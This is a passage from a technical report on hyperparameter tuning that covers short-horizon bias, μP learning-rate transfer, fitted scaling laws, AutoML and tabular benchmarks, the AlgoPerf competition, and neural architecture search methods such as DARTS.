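Early stopping works badly when the settings that do best after a short run would not do best after a long one. The learning rate, the setting that mattered on every dataset in Bergstra and Bengio's study, is prone to this problem. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) shows that short runs favor learning rates that are too low.

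A simplified loss can explain why early comparisons are biased toward low learning rates. The loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, and every gradient is noisy. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce around in the steep directions, which temporarily keeps the loss high. But it also moves them faster along the flat directions, where most of the long-run progress lies. If the curvature is 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a flat one, 300 steps at a learning rate of 1 take the weights, on average, 95% of the way to the best point in the flat direction. At a rate of 0.1, they get only 26% of the way. But the higher rate leaves 19 times as much variance in the steep direction. An early comparison can penalize this noise, even though lowering the rate at the end of training would remove most of it. The bias disappears if there is no noise or if the curvature is equal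 in all directions.

Wu and colleagues then had a program choose learning rates for real networks based on results after short runs. With runs of 100 steps, it chose rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude. The program followed gradients rather than using successive halving, and most halving schedules allow far more than 100 steps. But the bias comes from scoring settings early, so it could affect any method that relies on early scores.

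Similar reversals occur in language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven training algorithms, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights, on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights. Loss curves sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell toward the end of training, so a ranking from the middle of a run could be wrong. One remedy is to give each short run its own complete schedule, so that the learning rate falls before the run is scored. The surviving settings must then restart training in every round, which raises the total in the example from 81 epochs to 108.

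Some settings should also change with the amount of training or data. Li and colleagues give the example of decision trees, which should be deeper when there is more data. A test on a small sample therefore favors trees that are too shallow for the full dataset. They suggest replacing such a setting with one that depends less on the amount of data, such as the minimum number of examples in each final branch.

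In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how often early results mislead when short runs use less data instead of fewer epochs. They trained standard models on growing portions of business-style data tables. About 14% of the learning curves were irregular, meaning that the error at some point rose with more data or did not level off smoothly. They then ran successive halving on two groups of five models. It nearly always chose the best or second-best model in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently. They used default settings throughout, so the figures could differ for tuned models.

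### No free lunch and the shape of real problems

Each of these methods depends on some regularity, for example that nearby settings score alike or that early leaders stay ahead. Without any such regularity, no search method is better than another. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this in 1997 with their no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that all search algorithms that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of settings.

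Suppose each of three learning rates is either good or bad, and all eight combinations are equally likely. If a program tries the first rate and finds it good, four combinations remain. The second rate is good in two of them, and so is the third, so the result doesn't help the program choose which to try next. The same is true after a bad result. Averaged over all eight combinations, Bayesian optimization is therefore no better than a program that deliberately avoids rates close to those that worked.

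The usual reply is that real tuning problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. In nearly all the assignments of scores to settings that the theorem covers, neighboring settings have unrelated scores, whereas a real network trained at a learning rate of 0.11 usually scores much like one trained at 0.10. The theorem still implies that a claim that one method is better must rest on evidence about the kind of problem at hand.

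In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) cite earlier work by Pushak and Hoos, who found that the loss in AutoML problems often has a single valley. They also cite a less encouraging result from Sohl-Dickstein, who found intricate, fractal patterns at the boundary between settings where training works and settings where it fails. Lourie, He and Cho's own theory covers only the region around the best settings, where they propose that the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl plus normally distributed noise from the random seed.

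This gives a formula for the progress of random search. In a quadratic bowl, the settings whose loss is within a gap δ of the best fill an ellipsoid, and its width in each direction grows with the square root of δ. If noise is ignored, the chance that a random trial lands inside is therefore proportional to

δ^(d/2)

where d is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in which the loss actually changes. Halving the gap takes 2^(d/2) times as many trials: twice as many if d is 2, four times if d is 4 and 32 times if d is 10. The formula makes Bergstra and Bengio's argument precise, because hyperparameters that do not affect the loss add nothing to d.

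Lourie and colleagues tested the theory by running 1,024 random trials in each of three cases, which were training a language model with 33 million weights, fine-tuning a larger language model, and training an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The predicted distribution of scores closely matched the actual one among the best 44% of trials in the first case, 57% in the second and 34% in the third. The simple region was therefore large enough for random search to usually reach it within the first few trials.

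They also retrained eight of the ResNet settings 128 times each. The scores followed a bell curve for all but the worst settings, and the standard deviation was about 0.12 points of error for each of the better ones. Because the noise does not shrink near the best settings, a lucky score is more likely to determine which setting is chosen late in a search.

An engineer can fit the formula to the first trials of a search to estimate how much further trials would help. In the tests, 48 trials gave useful bounds on progress beyond the 48th, while a method without the theory gave no useful bounds after the eighth. The evidence comes from three fairly small models, and Lourie and colleagues judged by eye where the simple region began. They suggest that Bayesian optimization could improve by assuming a quadratic bowl, but they did not build such a method.

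### Choices that remain with the engineer

Adding hyperparameters makes the search harder for every method. Li and colleagues note that random search will eventually find the best settings however the scores vary, but the number of trials it needs can grow exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Bayesian optimization can have the same exponential growth unless it makes further assumptions, such as that only a few hyperparameters matter. Versions that assume this depend on a good guess of how many matter.

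Someone must therefore decide what to search and over what range. Ferreira and colleagues used a program to extract 14 hyperparameters from a training script, but they set the ranges by hand, such as 4 to 24 layers. A narrow range saves trials only if it contains the best value. Their range for weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, was 0 to 0.5. This includes the best value that Wen and colleagues found for the training algorithm AdamW, about 0.1, but excludes the best value for Lion, another training algorithm, which was about 0.6. None of the search algorithms described here can propose a value outside its range, even if scores keep improving toward the edge.

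The engineer must also choose the metric. Ferreira's study used the model's loss after five minutes of training on one GPU. This favors settings that help a model learn quickly, which may not suit a run of several weeks. Even with a suitable metric, a better search algorithm can be more prone to picking settings that score well by chance. Li and colleagues compared several algorithms on 117 datasets, using a space of 110 hyperparameters. The Bayesian methods beat Hyperband by a larger margin on the validation data used to guide the search than on the test data.

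## Predicting good settings for large models from small ones

The search algorithms in the previous section all have to train the model the engineer wants to tune, at least for a while. For the largest models this is too expensive, because the whole budget may pay for only one full run. A random search with 59 trials would cost as much as 59 finished models. Engineers therefore tune small models and calculate the settings for the large one. They can build the network so that the same settings suit every size, or fit a formula to the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate.

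### Why the best learning rate depends on width

The width of a network is the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192, using the usual setup, and found that the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. The widest network did very badly or failed to train at all at the learning rate that was best for the narrowest.

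The reason lies in how a unit adds up its inputs. In a hidden layer of width n, each unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and sums the results. Before training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only with √n. The usual setup offsets this by making the starting weights smaller in wider networks, in proportion to 1/√n. During training, however, the changes to the weights tend to line up with the inputs, so they add up instead of canceling. Adam, the training algorithm from which AdamW derives, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. This gives

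change in the sum ≈ n × η × typical input

If a typical input is 1 and η is 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1 at width 4,096. The sum starts at around 1 in both networks, so a value of η that causes a moderate change in the narrow network causes a very large one in the wide network.

Dividing the learning rate by 16 everywhere would fix the hidden layers but slow down the embedding layer, the table that turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of n numbers. The network looks these numbers up without summing over the width, so each one moves by about η per step at any width. The maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived, therefore has a separate rule for each type of layer. Suppose an engineer using Adam finds that 0.006 is the best rate at width 256 and wants to train at width 4,096:

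| Layer | Starting variance, usual setup | Starting variance, μP | Learning rate, usual setup | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hidden | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 | 0.006 | 0.000375 |
| Output | Divided by 16 | Divided by 256 | 0.006 | 0.000375 |

In language models, μP also changes the attention layers, which compare tokens by taking the dot product of two lists of d numbers. It divides the result by d instead of √d because the two lists become correlated during training. With μP, the best learning rate for the CIFAR-10 networks was the same at width 128 as at 8,192.

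The theory describes infinitely wide networks, and two networks close enough to that limit should share their best settings. But a small network that close in every respect would also perform as well as the large one, making the large one unnecessary. The method is useful only because the best settings stop changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why this happens. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate carries over for networks without nonlinear steps, and its experiments suggest that the result extends to ordinary networks.

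### What the transfer experiments cost

*Tensor Programs V* tested the method by running random search on a small proxy model and copying the best settings to a larger model. BLEU is a standard score for machine translation, and higher is better.

| Target | Proxy | Trials on proxy | Tuning cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation, 40 million weights | 4 million | 64 | Same as 5 full-size trials | Median BLEU 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning at full size |
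| English–German translation, 211 million | 15 million | 64 | Same as 3 full-size trials | Median BLEU 26.34; two of three full-size searches failed |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 256 | One full training run | Test loss 1.683, against 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 467 | 7% of a full training run | Validation loss 1.98, against 2.03 with published settings |

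In the first three cases the team also copied settings from the small model under the usual setup, and training diverged every time.

For GPT-3, the proxy had width 256 and the target 4,096. Of the 467 trials, 350 used 4 billion tokens and 117 used 16 billion, while the target trained on 300 billion. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the search cost

40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) = 6.5%

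of the final run. One of the shorter trials cost about 1/12,500 of it. More than a fifth of the trials diverged, which matters little at that price. Of the six settings in the search, the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights mattered most, much as Bergstra and Bengio found on far smaller networks.

The tuned model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion weights on most tasks. But the comparison with the 6.7-billion-weight baseline was flawed. The team discovered afterwards that the baseline encoded word positions differently, and it also ran at lower numerical precision. Some of the improvement over the baseline may come from those differences.

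Companies have nevertheless adopted the approach. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models trained with versions of μP and note that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

### Why it works is disputed

*Tensor Programs V* warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, would not transfer well. Weight decay also affects whether the learning rate transfers. At each step AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from training, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If μP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, that fraction is four times smaller in the wide network. If the engineer also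 multiplies λ by 16, the increase cancels μP's reduction and the fraction is the same at both widths.

Kosson and colleagues trained language models of up to a billion weights and found that learning rates transferred well only when λ rose in this way. According to their measurements, this is because the changes to the weights lined up with the inputs, as μP assumes, only briefly at the start of training. After that, a wide network no longer needed smaller relative steps. On this account, μP mainly provides a gentler start, and they could sometimes get the same benefit without μP by raising the learning rate more gradually.

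Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, offer a different explanation. They started from a setup in which every layer's learning rate falls with width, listed the four ways μP differs from it, and tested all 16 combinations. Keeping the embedding layer's rate high accounted for nearly all of μP's advantage. The two findings are compatible because Kosson and colleagues asked whether the hidden layers' rate should fall with width, while Kalra and Barkeshli assumed it should and asked what happens if the embedding layer's rate falls too.

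### Depth, training length and new training algorithms

The original theory covers only width. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the best learning rate fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With a correction called Depth-μP, which scales down each layer's contribution in deeper networks, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The best loss at each depth was about the same with or without the correction, so its benefit is to reduce the tuning needed when depth changes.

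Researchers disagree about which correction to use. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that a Depth-μP-style rule failed to transfer the learning rate across depths when used with another training algorithm. An Apple study, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025), found that scaling each layer's contribution by 1/√depth worked as well as scaling it by 1/depth, although earlier work had reported that the square-root version transferred poorly.

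The best learning rate also depends on training length. With the batch size fixed, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long needs half the rate. This seems to contradict the short-horizon bias in the previous section, where short runs favored rates that were too low. The results probably differ because Mlodozeniec's team lowered the learning rate fully in every run before scoring it, which removes most of the noise behind that bias. *Tensor Programs V* reported that its GPT-3 trials at 4 and 16 billion tokens agreed on the best settings, but its search covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and could easily have missed a twofold difference.

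A new training algorithm can require a new rule. Muon, which appeared in 2024, adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating every weight separately. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) tested several rules for Muon. Only scaling by the square root of the ratio of a matrix's output size to its input size kept the best learning rate fixed across widths. For a square matrix, that rule leaves the rate unchanged at any width, whereas a rule from large industrial models, combined with μP's rule for Adam, would divide the rate by four between widths 256 and 4,096. *Extending μP* (2026) also reports good transfer with the square-root ratio rule, but *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) describes the question as unsettled.

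### Formulas fitted to thousands of runs

The alternative to μP needs no theory of the network. An engineer finds the best learning rate and batch size at several small scales, fits a power law, and reads off the values for the large model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models for this purpose, using nearly a million GPU hours. Their formulas, which they call the Step Law, are

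learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of weights, not counting the embedding layer, and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the model multiplies the best learning rate by 0.61, and doubling the data multiplies it by 1.24. For a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the prediction is

learning rate = 1.79 × (10^9)^−0.713 × (10^11)^0.307 = 0.0016

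batch size = 0.58 × (10^11)^0.571 = 1.1 million tokens

Li, Zheng and colleagues left this case out of the fit and then trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.1% of the lowest loss they found. The law also worked for other mixtures of training data and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

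*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to its own runs and got different exponents. The table compares both with two laws from 2024, one from the company DeepSeek and one from Porian and colleagues. C is training compute, taken as 6ND.

| Law | Learning rate | Prediction for 1 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
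| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.3188 × C^−0.125 | 0.0008 |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × N^−0.36 | 0.0021 |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025 | 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307 | 0.0016 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, 2026 | 0.371 × N^−0.417 × D^0.0862 | 0.0006 |

The highest prediction is more than three times the lowest. Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate schedule. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the common practice of ending at a tenth of the peak rate makes lower peaks look better than they do when the schedule ends at a small fixed value. In their test at this size, which used their own schedule, DeepSeek's settings gave a loss 0.93% above the best, and Porian's gave a loss 0.37% above it.

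The laws differ on whether the best learning rate rises or falls with more data. Ajroldi and colleagues found both results in the same set of runs. When they tuned learning rate and batch size together, the best rate rose slightly with more data, because the best batch size also grew and larger batches work better with higher rates. With the batch size fixed, the best rate fell, as it did for the Apple team. An engineer who takes the learning rate from one of these laws but sets the batch size to suit the hardware could therefore adjust the rate in the wrong direction.

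### How far the formulas reach

Extrapolation is also less accurate than a straight line on a logarithmic plot suggests. Ajroldi and colleagues predicted learning rates for a held-out model with 1.7 billion weights and missed the best rates on their grid by 37% on average. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 to 707 million weights and found that the line bends upward, so a straight line fitted to small runs gives too low a rate for large ones. When they used short runs that took 13% of the compute of a full-size sweep, the predicted rate raised the loss by only 0.0066, but making up that difference would have taken 17% more training compute. Fitting the law to how much the weights change direction at each step, instead of to the learning rate itself, cut the extra compute to 1.2%.

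Other tests are more favorable. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on a small dataset and predicted settings for a run 16 times larger than any in its sweep. The predicted settings worked better than leaving settings fixed or adjusting them by common rules of thumb.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a fitted law with μP on mixture-of-experts models of 4 and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The fitted law did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the fitted law and 42.2% with μP. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to newer network designs, which normalize the values inside attention layers and so prevent the instability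 that μP was meant to fix. But their version of μP combined rules from several papers for width, depth, weight decay and training length, and a flaw in any one of them could have lowered its score by a point.

Small models can be poor guides to good fine-tuning settings for large ones. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studied DPO, a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Settings that ranked high for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights tended to rank low for models of 4 to 14 billion. A short run of the target model was a better guide than results from a model of a neighboring size.

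### The search that remains

When settings transfer from small models to large ones, an engineer can calculate the large model's learning rate, so neither people nor software need to search for it. The remaining search is on small models, where each trial takes so little compute that a program can run hundreds, even if many of them fail.

Trials on small models take little compute, so it is also practical to tune settings that engineers usually leave alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave 13 types of network component their own learning rates, weight decay and other settings, and had a program search for the best combination on a model with 50 million weights. Standard random search and Bayesian optimization struggled because training collapsed abruptly when settings crossed boundaries that were hard to predict. A random search that stayed close to its best result so far worked better. With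 a single value of each setting for the whole network, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. The team then transferred the settings, without further tuning, to a run with about 600 times the compute, where they still sped up training by a factor of 1.32. Zhou and colleagues gained nothing from separate learning rates for four groups of weights, though they tuned far fewer settings. Agents can also do such small-scale work, and some of the changes they found on a small language model have carried over to a larger one.

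Someone must still decide whether a rule applies to a given model. *Tensor Programs V* suggests training networks of several widths for a few steps and checking whether the values inside any layer grow or shrink with width. This check takes little compute, can be automated, and catches mistakes in the code. It would not have caught the problem with weight decay, which appears only later in training.

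## Controlled tests of automated tuning and architecture search

An engineer can hand the whole search to software when a trial takes minutes instead of weeks. This is practical for small proxy models and for most of the data tables that businesses use. The size of the gain depends on what the software is compared with, and in controlled tests some of the strongest alternatives have been very simple, such as random search or a fixed set of well-chosen defaults.

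### Guided search against random search

In a 2016 blog post called "The News on Auto-tuning", the optimization researcher Benjamin Recht argued that random search with twice the budget is hard to beat. He drew on experiments by Kevin Jamieson, one of the inventors of Hyperband. Jamieson's team had tuned models on 117 datasets with random search and two guided methods, TPE and SMAC (a form of Bayesian optimization that uses decision trees as its statistical model). The guided methods came out well ahead when the team ranked all three by test error. But in a ranking, a win by a hundredth of a point counts as much as a win by five points. Li and colleagues picked 12 of the datasets at random and compared the actual errors after an hour of search, and no method clearly beat the others. When they ran random search at twice the speed, it beat both guided methods. Irpan (2017) adds that buying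 more machines is sometimes easier than building a cleverer search into existing software.

Li and colleagues defend the test as fair to the guided methods, which need many trials to learn from. The search space had 110 hyperparameters, but they argue that it is highly structured and really has only about 15 dimensions. Random search also completed at least 200 trials on more than half of the datasets, and 400 on a quarter of them.

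Results were very different in the black-box optimization challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Each team submitted a program that proposes settings, and the organizers ran it without human help on tuning problems the team had not seen. The problems involved standard machine learning models. Each program could propose 16 batches of eight settings, or 128 trials in all, and the organizers scored it on the validation results it reached. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* estimates that random search would have needed more than 100 times as many trials to match the best entries.

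A tuning method that needs 100 times fewer trials than random search may still improve accuracy only slightly. Under the formula that Lourie and colleagues derived for random search, if four hyperparameters matter, the gap to the best possible score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Doubling the trials closes 29% of the gap, and multiplying them by 100 closes 90%. If random search is within half a point of the best score, 100 times as many trials would gain at most 0.45 points.

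This does not explain why doubling the trials was enough in one test and far from enough in the other. The programs were different, since the 2020 teams had four more years of research to draw on and built their entries for this kind of problem. Jamieson's team also compared test errors, while the challenge used validation scores, which a guided search can inflate by favoring settings that scored well by chance. The search spaces differed too. In Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026), *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, a talk marking an award for their 2016 work, Jamieson says that Bayesian optimization works well with up to about five hyperparameters and a smooth loss. The space for the 117 datasets had three times as many dimensions, whereas each problem in the challenge involved a single model with a handful of settings.

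Later evidence favors guided search, though not every version of it. *A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (Kégl, 2023) compared all the search programs in Ray Tune, a popular software library. Most beat random search, but only three clearly stood out. One of the three was HEBO, which won the 2020 challenge and came from Huawei, where Kégl also works. Jamieson has also become somewhat more favorable to guided search. In the talk, Jamieson repeats the result about doubling the budget, but admits to having resisted putting a TPE-like method inside Hyperband and now says that the combination works very well.

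The choice therefore depends mainly on how much time and money each trial takes. An engineer with idle machines and a model that trains in a minute loses little by running twice as many random trials. If each trial takes a day on expensive hardware, even a modest reduction in trials justifies the extra software.

### How AutoML systems choose and combine models

These tests tuned a fixed set of models. An engineer with a table of customer records must also decide how to fill in missing values, how to turn categories into numbers, and whether to use a linear model, a neural network or a collection of decision trees. AutoML systems make these choices too, and most keep several models instead of one.

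Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, describe how the leading systems work. Auto-sklearn searches over pipelines, which are sequences of processing steps ending in a model. It goes through four steps:

1. It summarizes the new dataset with 38 statistics and looks up the 25 most similar of 208 stored datasets.
2. It tries the pipelines that worked best on those.
3. It continues with Bayesian optimization, which proposes further pipelines and settings.
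4. It combines the models it has trained along the way into an ensemble, a group whose predictions it averages.

For the last step it uses a method that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2004. The program starts with the model that has the best validation score. It then tries adding each model to the group, keeps the addition that most improves the group's average prediction, and repeats. It can add the same model more than once, so if after ten rounds it has picked one model five times, another three times and a third twice, their weights in the average are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

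Averaging helps because different models make different mistakes. Suppose k models are equally good, each has errors that average out to zero with variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the averaged error = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by 32%, even though no individual model has improved. If all the models make the same errors, the correlation is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance. Adding a weak model that makes unusual errors can therefore improve an ensemble more than adding a slightly better copy of the strongest model.

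AutoGluon relies on this effect so heavily that the version Gijsbers and colleagues describe does no hyperparameter tuning. Its developers chose a set of models and settings in advance, and the program trains as many of them as time allows. It arranges them in three layers. Models in the first layer learn from the data. The second layer uses the same types of models, but trains them on both the data and the first layer's predictions. They can then learn, for example, that one first-layer model is unreliable for new customers. The third layer averages the second layer's predictions using Caruana's method. With more time, AutoGluon retrains the same configurations on different splits of the data instead of looking for better settings.

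### What the tabular benchmarks found

Gijsbers and colleagues tested nine open-source AutoML systems, some in several modes, on 71 classification tasks and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number). Each system had eight processor cores and one or four hours. When a system crashed or ran far over time, the team gave it the score of a model that ignores its input and always makes the same prediction. They admit this is harsh, but crashes happened mostly on certain kinds of data, so leaving out those runs would have rewarded systems for failing on hard problems.

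AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting without tuning anything, but its lead over the second-placed system was usually too small to be statistically significant. TPOT, which evolves pipelines by mutation and selection, was usually the worst, and the other systems ranked close together. For comparison, the team included a random forest (a large group of decision trees) with one hyperparameter tuned over at most 11 values, to represent a person's typical first attempt. All the systems except TPOT ranked above it, but only AutoGluon and LightAutoML did significantly better in every setting.

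Quadrupling the time improved results only slightly. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that limited search spaces held the other systems back, because if the best result requires a stack of models, a system that cannot build one will not reach that result with more time.

The benchmark compares whole systems, so it cannot prove that stacking is why AutoGluon won. Most of the results date from June 2023 and some from 2021. Several members of the team develop GAMA or H2O AutoML, which took part but did not win. The team left the second version of Auto-sklearn out of the ranking because its developers had used hundreds of public datasets to choose the pipelines it tries first, probably including many in the benchmark. Gijsbers and colleagues also discuss an older comparison with entrants in Kaggle competitions, in which people still found better solutions than AutoML systems. They consider it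 hard to interpret because the entries ranged from serious attempts to random test runs and most were several years old.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, separated the effect of tuning a model from the effect of combining several versions of it. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial problems and data with leaks, among others. *Position* (2026) counts 30 two-class, 8 multiclass and 13 regression tasks among the 51. For most of the 16 types of model, the team tried the default settings and 200 random configurations, then built an ensemble from those configurations. They trained about 25 million models in total, which took the equivalent of 15 years on one machine.

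CatBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it, ranked first under ordinary tuning, where the engineer keeps only the best configuration. It fell to fourth when the models from each search were combined into an ensemble, behind two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and another tree-based system, LightGBM. Keeping only one model therefore wastes some of what the search produced, though an ensemble takes longer to make each prediction.

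An ensemble drawn from all 16 model types did better still, beating each individual type and AutoGluon. The models with the most weight in the ensemble were not always the ones that ranked highest on their own. Erickson and colleagues suggest that the selection method partly favors models whose validation scores are better than their test scores, which is again selection on noise.

The benchmark also includes pretrained tabular models, which need little or no tuning. TabPFNv2, the strongest of these in the study, is a neural network trained on a very large number of artificial tables. An engineer gives it the labeled rows of a new table together with the rows to predict, and it makes its predictions without changing its weights. It accepts at most 10,000 training rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. On the 33 datasets within those limits, it beat the other models by a large margin, and a tuned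 ensemble of TabPFNv2 configurations also beat AutoGluon trained for four hours. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released by Prior Labs in November 2025, accepts up to 50,000 rows. Pretrained models move most of the tuning to their developers, who do it once for all users.

These results have some limits. Members of the TabArena team disclose that they helped develop AutoGluon, TabPFNv2, RealMLP and another pretrained model. The team used only random search, so the benchmark does not show how much a guided search would have added. They also did not construct new columns from the existing ones in each table, and they note that doing so could improve the results and change the ranking.

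### Training algorithms that need no tuning

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, tested whether software can also train neural networks without tuning. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its first round. Entrants supplied a training algorithm, and the organizers measured how quickly it trained each of eight networks to a target validation score on fixed hardware. The tasks included image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting clicks on advertisements. Entrants could not change the networks and could adapt only the batch size to each task.

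In the external tuning track, each algorithm could try five settings per task on separate machines, and the fastest run counted. In the self-tuning track, each algorithm had one machine, and any time spent trying settings counted as training time. The organizers carefully prepared a standard algorithm as the baseline for each track.

In the self-tuning track, only one of the five entries, Schedule-Free AdamW, beat the baseline. It was about 8% faster. It averages the weights over the course of training, so it needs no schedule for lowering the learning rate. NadamW Sequential, which tried several settings one after another, took more than twice as long as the winner to train one of the image classifiers. Another entry never reached the target on any task. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the competition, would pay a prize in a track only if a second, independent entry also beat the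 baseline, which did not happen in the self-tuning track.

Schedule-Free AdamW, the winner of the self-tuning track, was "self-tuning" in a limited sense, because it used the same settings for all eight tasks. People had found settings that worked on almost every task, and these beat the programs that searched for settings during the run. Schedule-Free AdamW was also 10% faster than the baseline from the external tuning track on the seven tasks that both completed, although that baseline had five machines. Distributed Shampoo, which won the external track, was 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW on the tasks that both completed, but it ran five trials at once and so needed roughly four times as much machine time.

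Neither track solved every task. No self-tuning entry reliably trained the ResNet-50 image classifier to its target, and only one entry in the other track did. Researchers have studied this network for years, and Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the settings used to derive the target may have suited it unusually well. A new problem would be harder than the competition in one respect, because entrants knew in advance what score was achievable and roughly how long training should take. None of the eight tasks involved a language model that generates text, so the results may not carry over to the models that now use the most computing power.

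### Searching for architectures

Architecture search applies the same idea to the layout of a network. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller output each design as a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers it connected to. A program then built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and measured its validation accuracy.

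The controller could not follow a gradient through this process, so Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which needs only a reward. If R is the reward, which depends on the validation accuracy, and b is a running average of recent rewards, the update is

change in the controller's weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log(probability of the design)

The update makes every choice in a network's design more likely if the network beats the recent average, and less likely if it falls short. Because a single reward reflects all the choices together, the controller needs many examples to learn which ones help. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time. The best design had an error of 4.47% on the test images. When they widened all its layers by hand, the error fell to 3.65%, close to the 3.46% of the best human design in their comparison.

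The following year, Google researchers reduced the search to a small block of layers called a cell. They stacked copies of the best cell into a full network by hand. The search used 500 GPUs for four days.

Most of that computing went into training candidates from scratch and then throwing their weights away. Weight sharing avoids this by training one large network that contains every candidate. To test a candidate, the program switches on only that candidate's connections and uses the weights they already have. Hieu Pham and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 in a system called ENAS, which ran a search in under 16 hours on a single GPU.

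DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published the same year, replaced the controller with gradients. Each connection in a cell may carry one of eight operations, such as a 3×3 filter, a pooling step, a plain copy of the input, or nothing at all. Choosing one of eight has no slope to follow, so DARTS uses all eight at once in a weighted mixture:

output = sum over operations i of pᵢ × operation i (input), with pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)

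The softmax function turns the numbers α into shares that add up to 1. Three operations with α values of 1, 0 and 0 would get shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. A small change in one α produces a small change in the output, so the program can compute a gradient for the architecture just as it does for the weights.

This is the two-level problem from the start of the report, with α in the place of the hyperparameters and w again standing for the weights. Training the network fully for every change in α would take far too long, so DARTS alternates between two short updates:

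1. It takes a step on α to lower the validation loss. In the more exact version, it measures that loss at the weights the network would have after one more training step, w − ξ × (gradient of the training loss), where ξ is the size of that step.
2. It takes a step on w to lower the training loss.

At the end, it keeps the strongest operations, discards the others and trains the resulting network from scratch.

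| Method | Year | Cost of the search | Reported test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | 2016 | 12,800 networks trained on 800 GPUs | 3.65% |
| Controller that designs cells | 2017 | 2,000 GPU-days | 2.40% |
| ENAS | 2018 | Under 16 hours on one GPU | 2.89% |
| DARTS | 2018 | 4 GPU-days | 2.76% |

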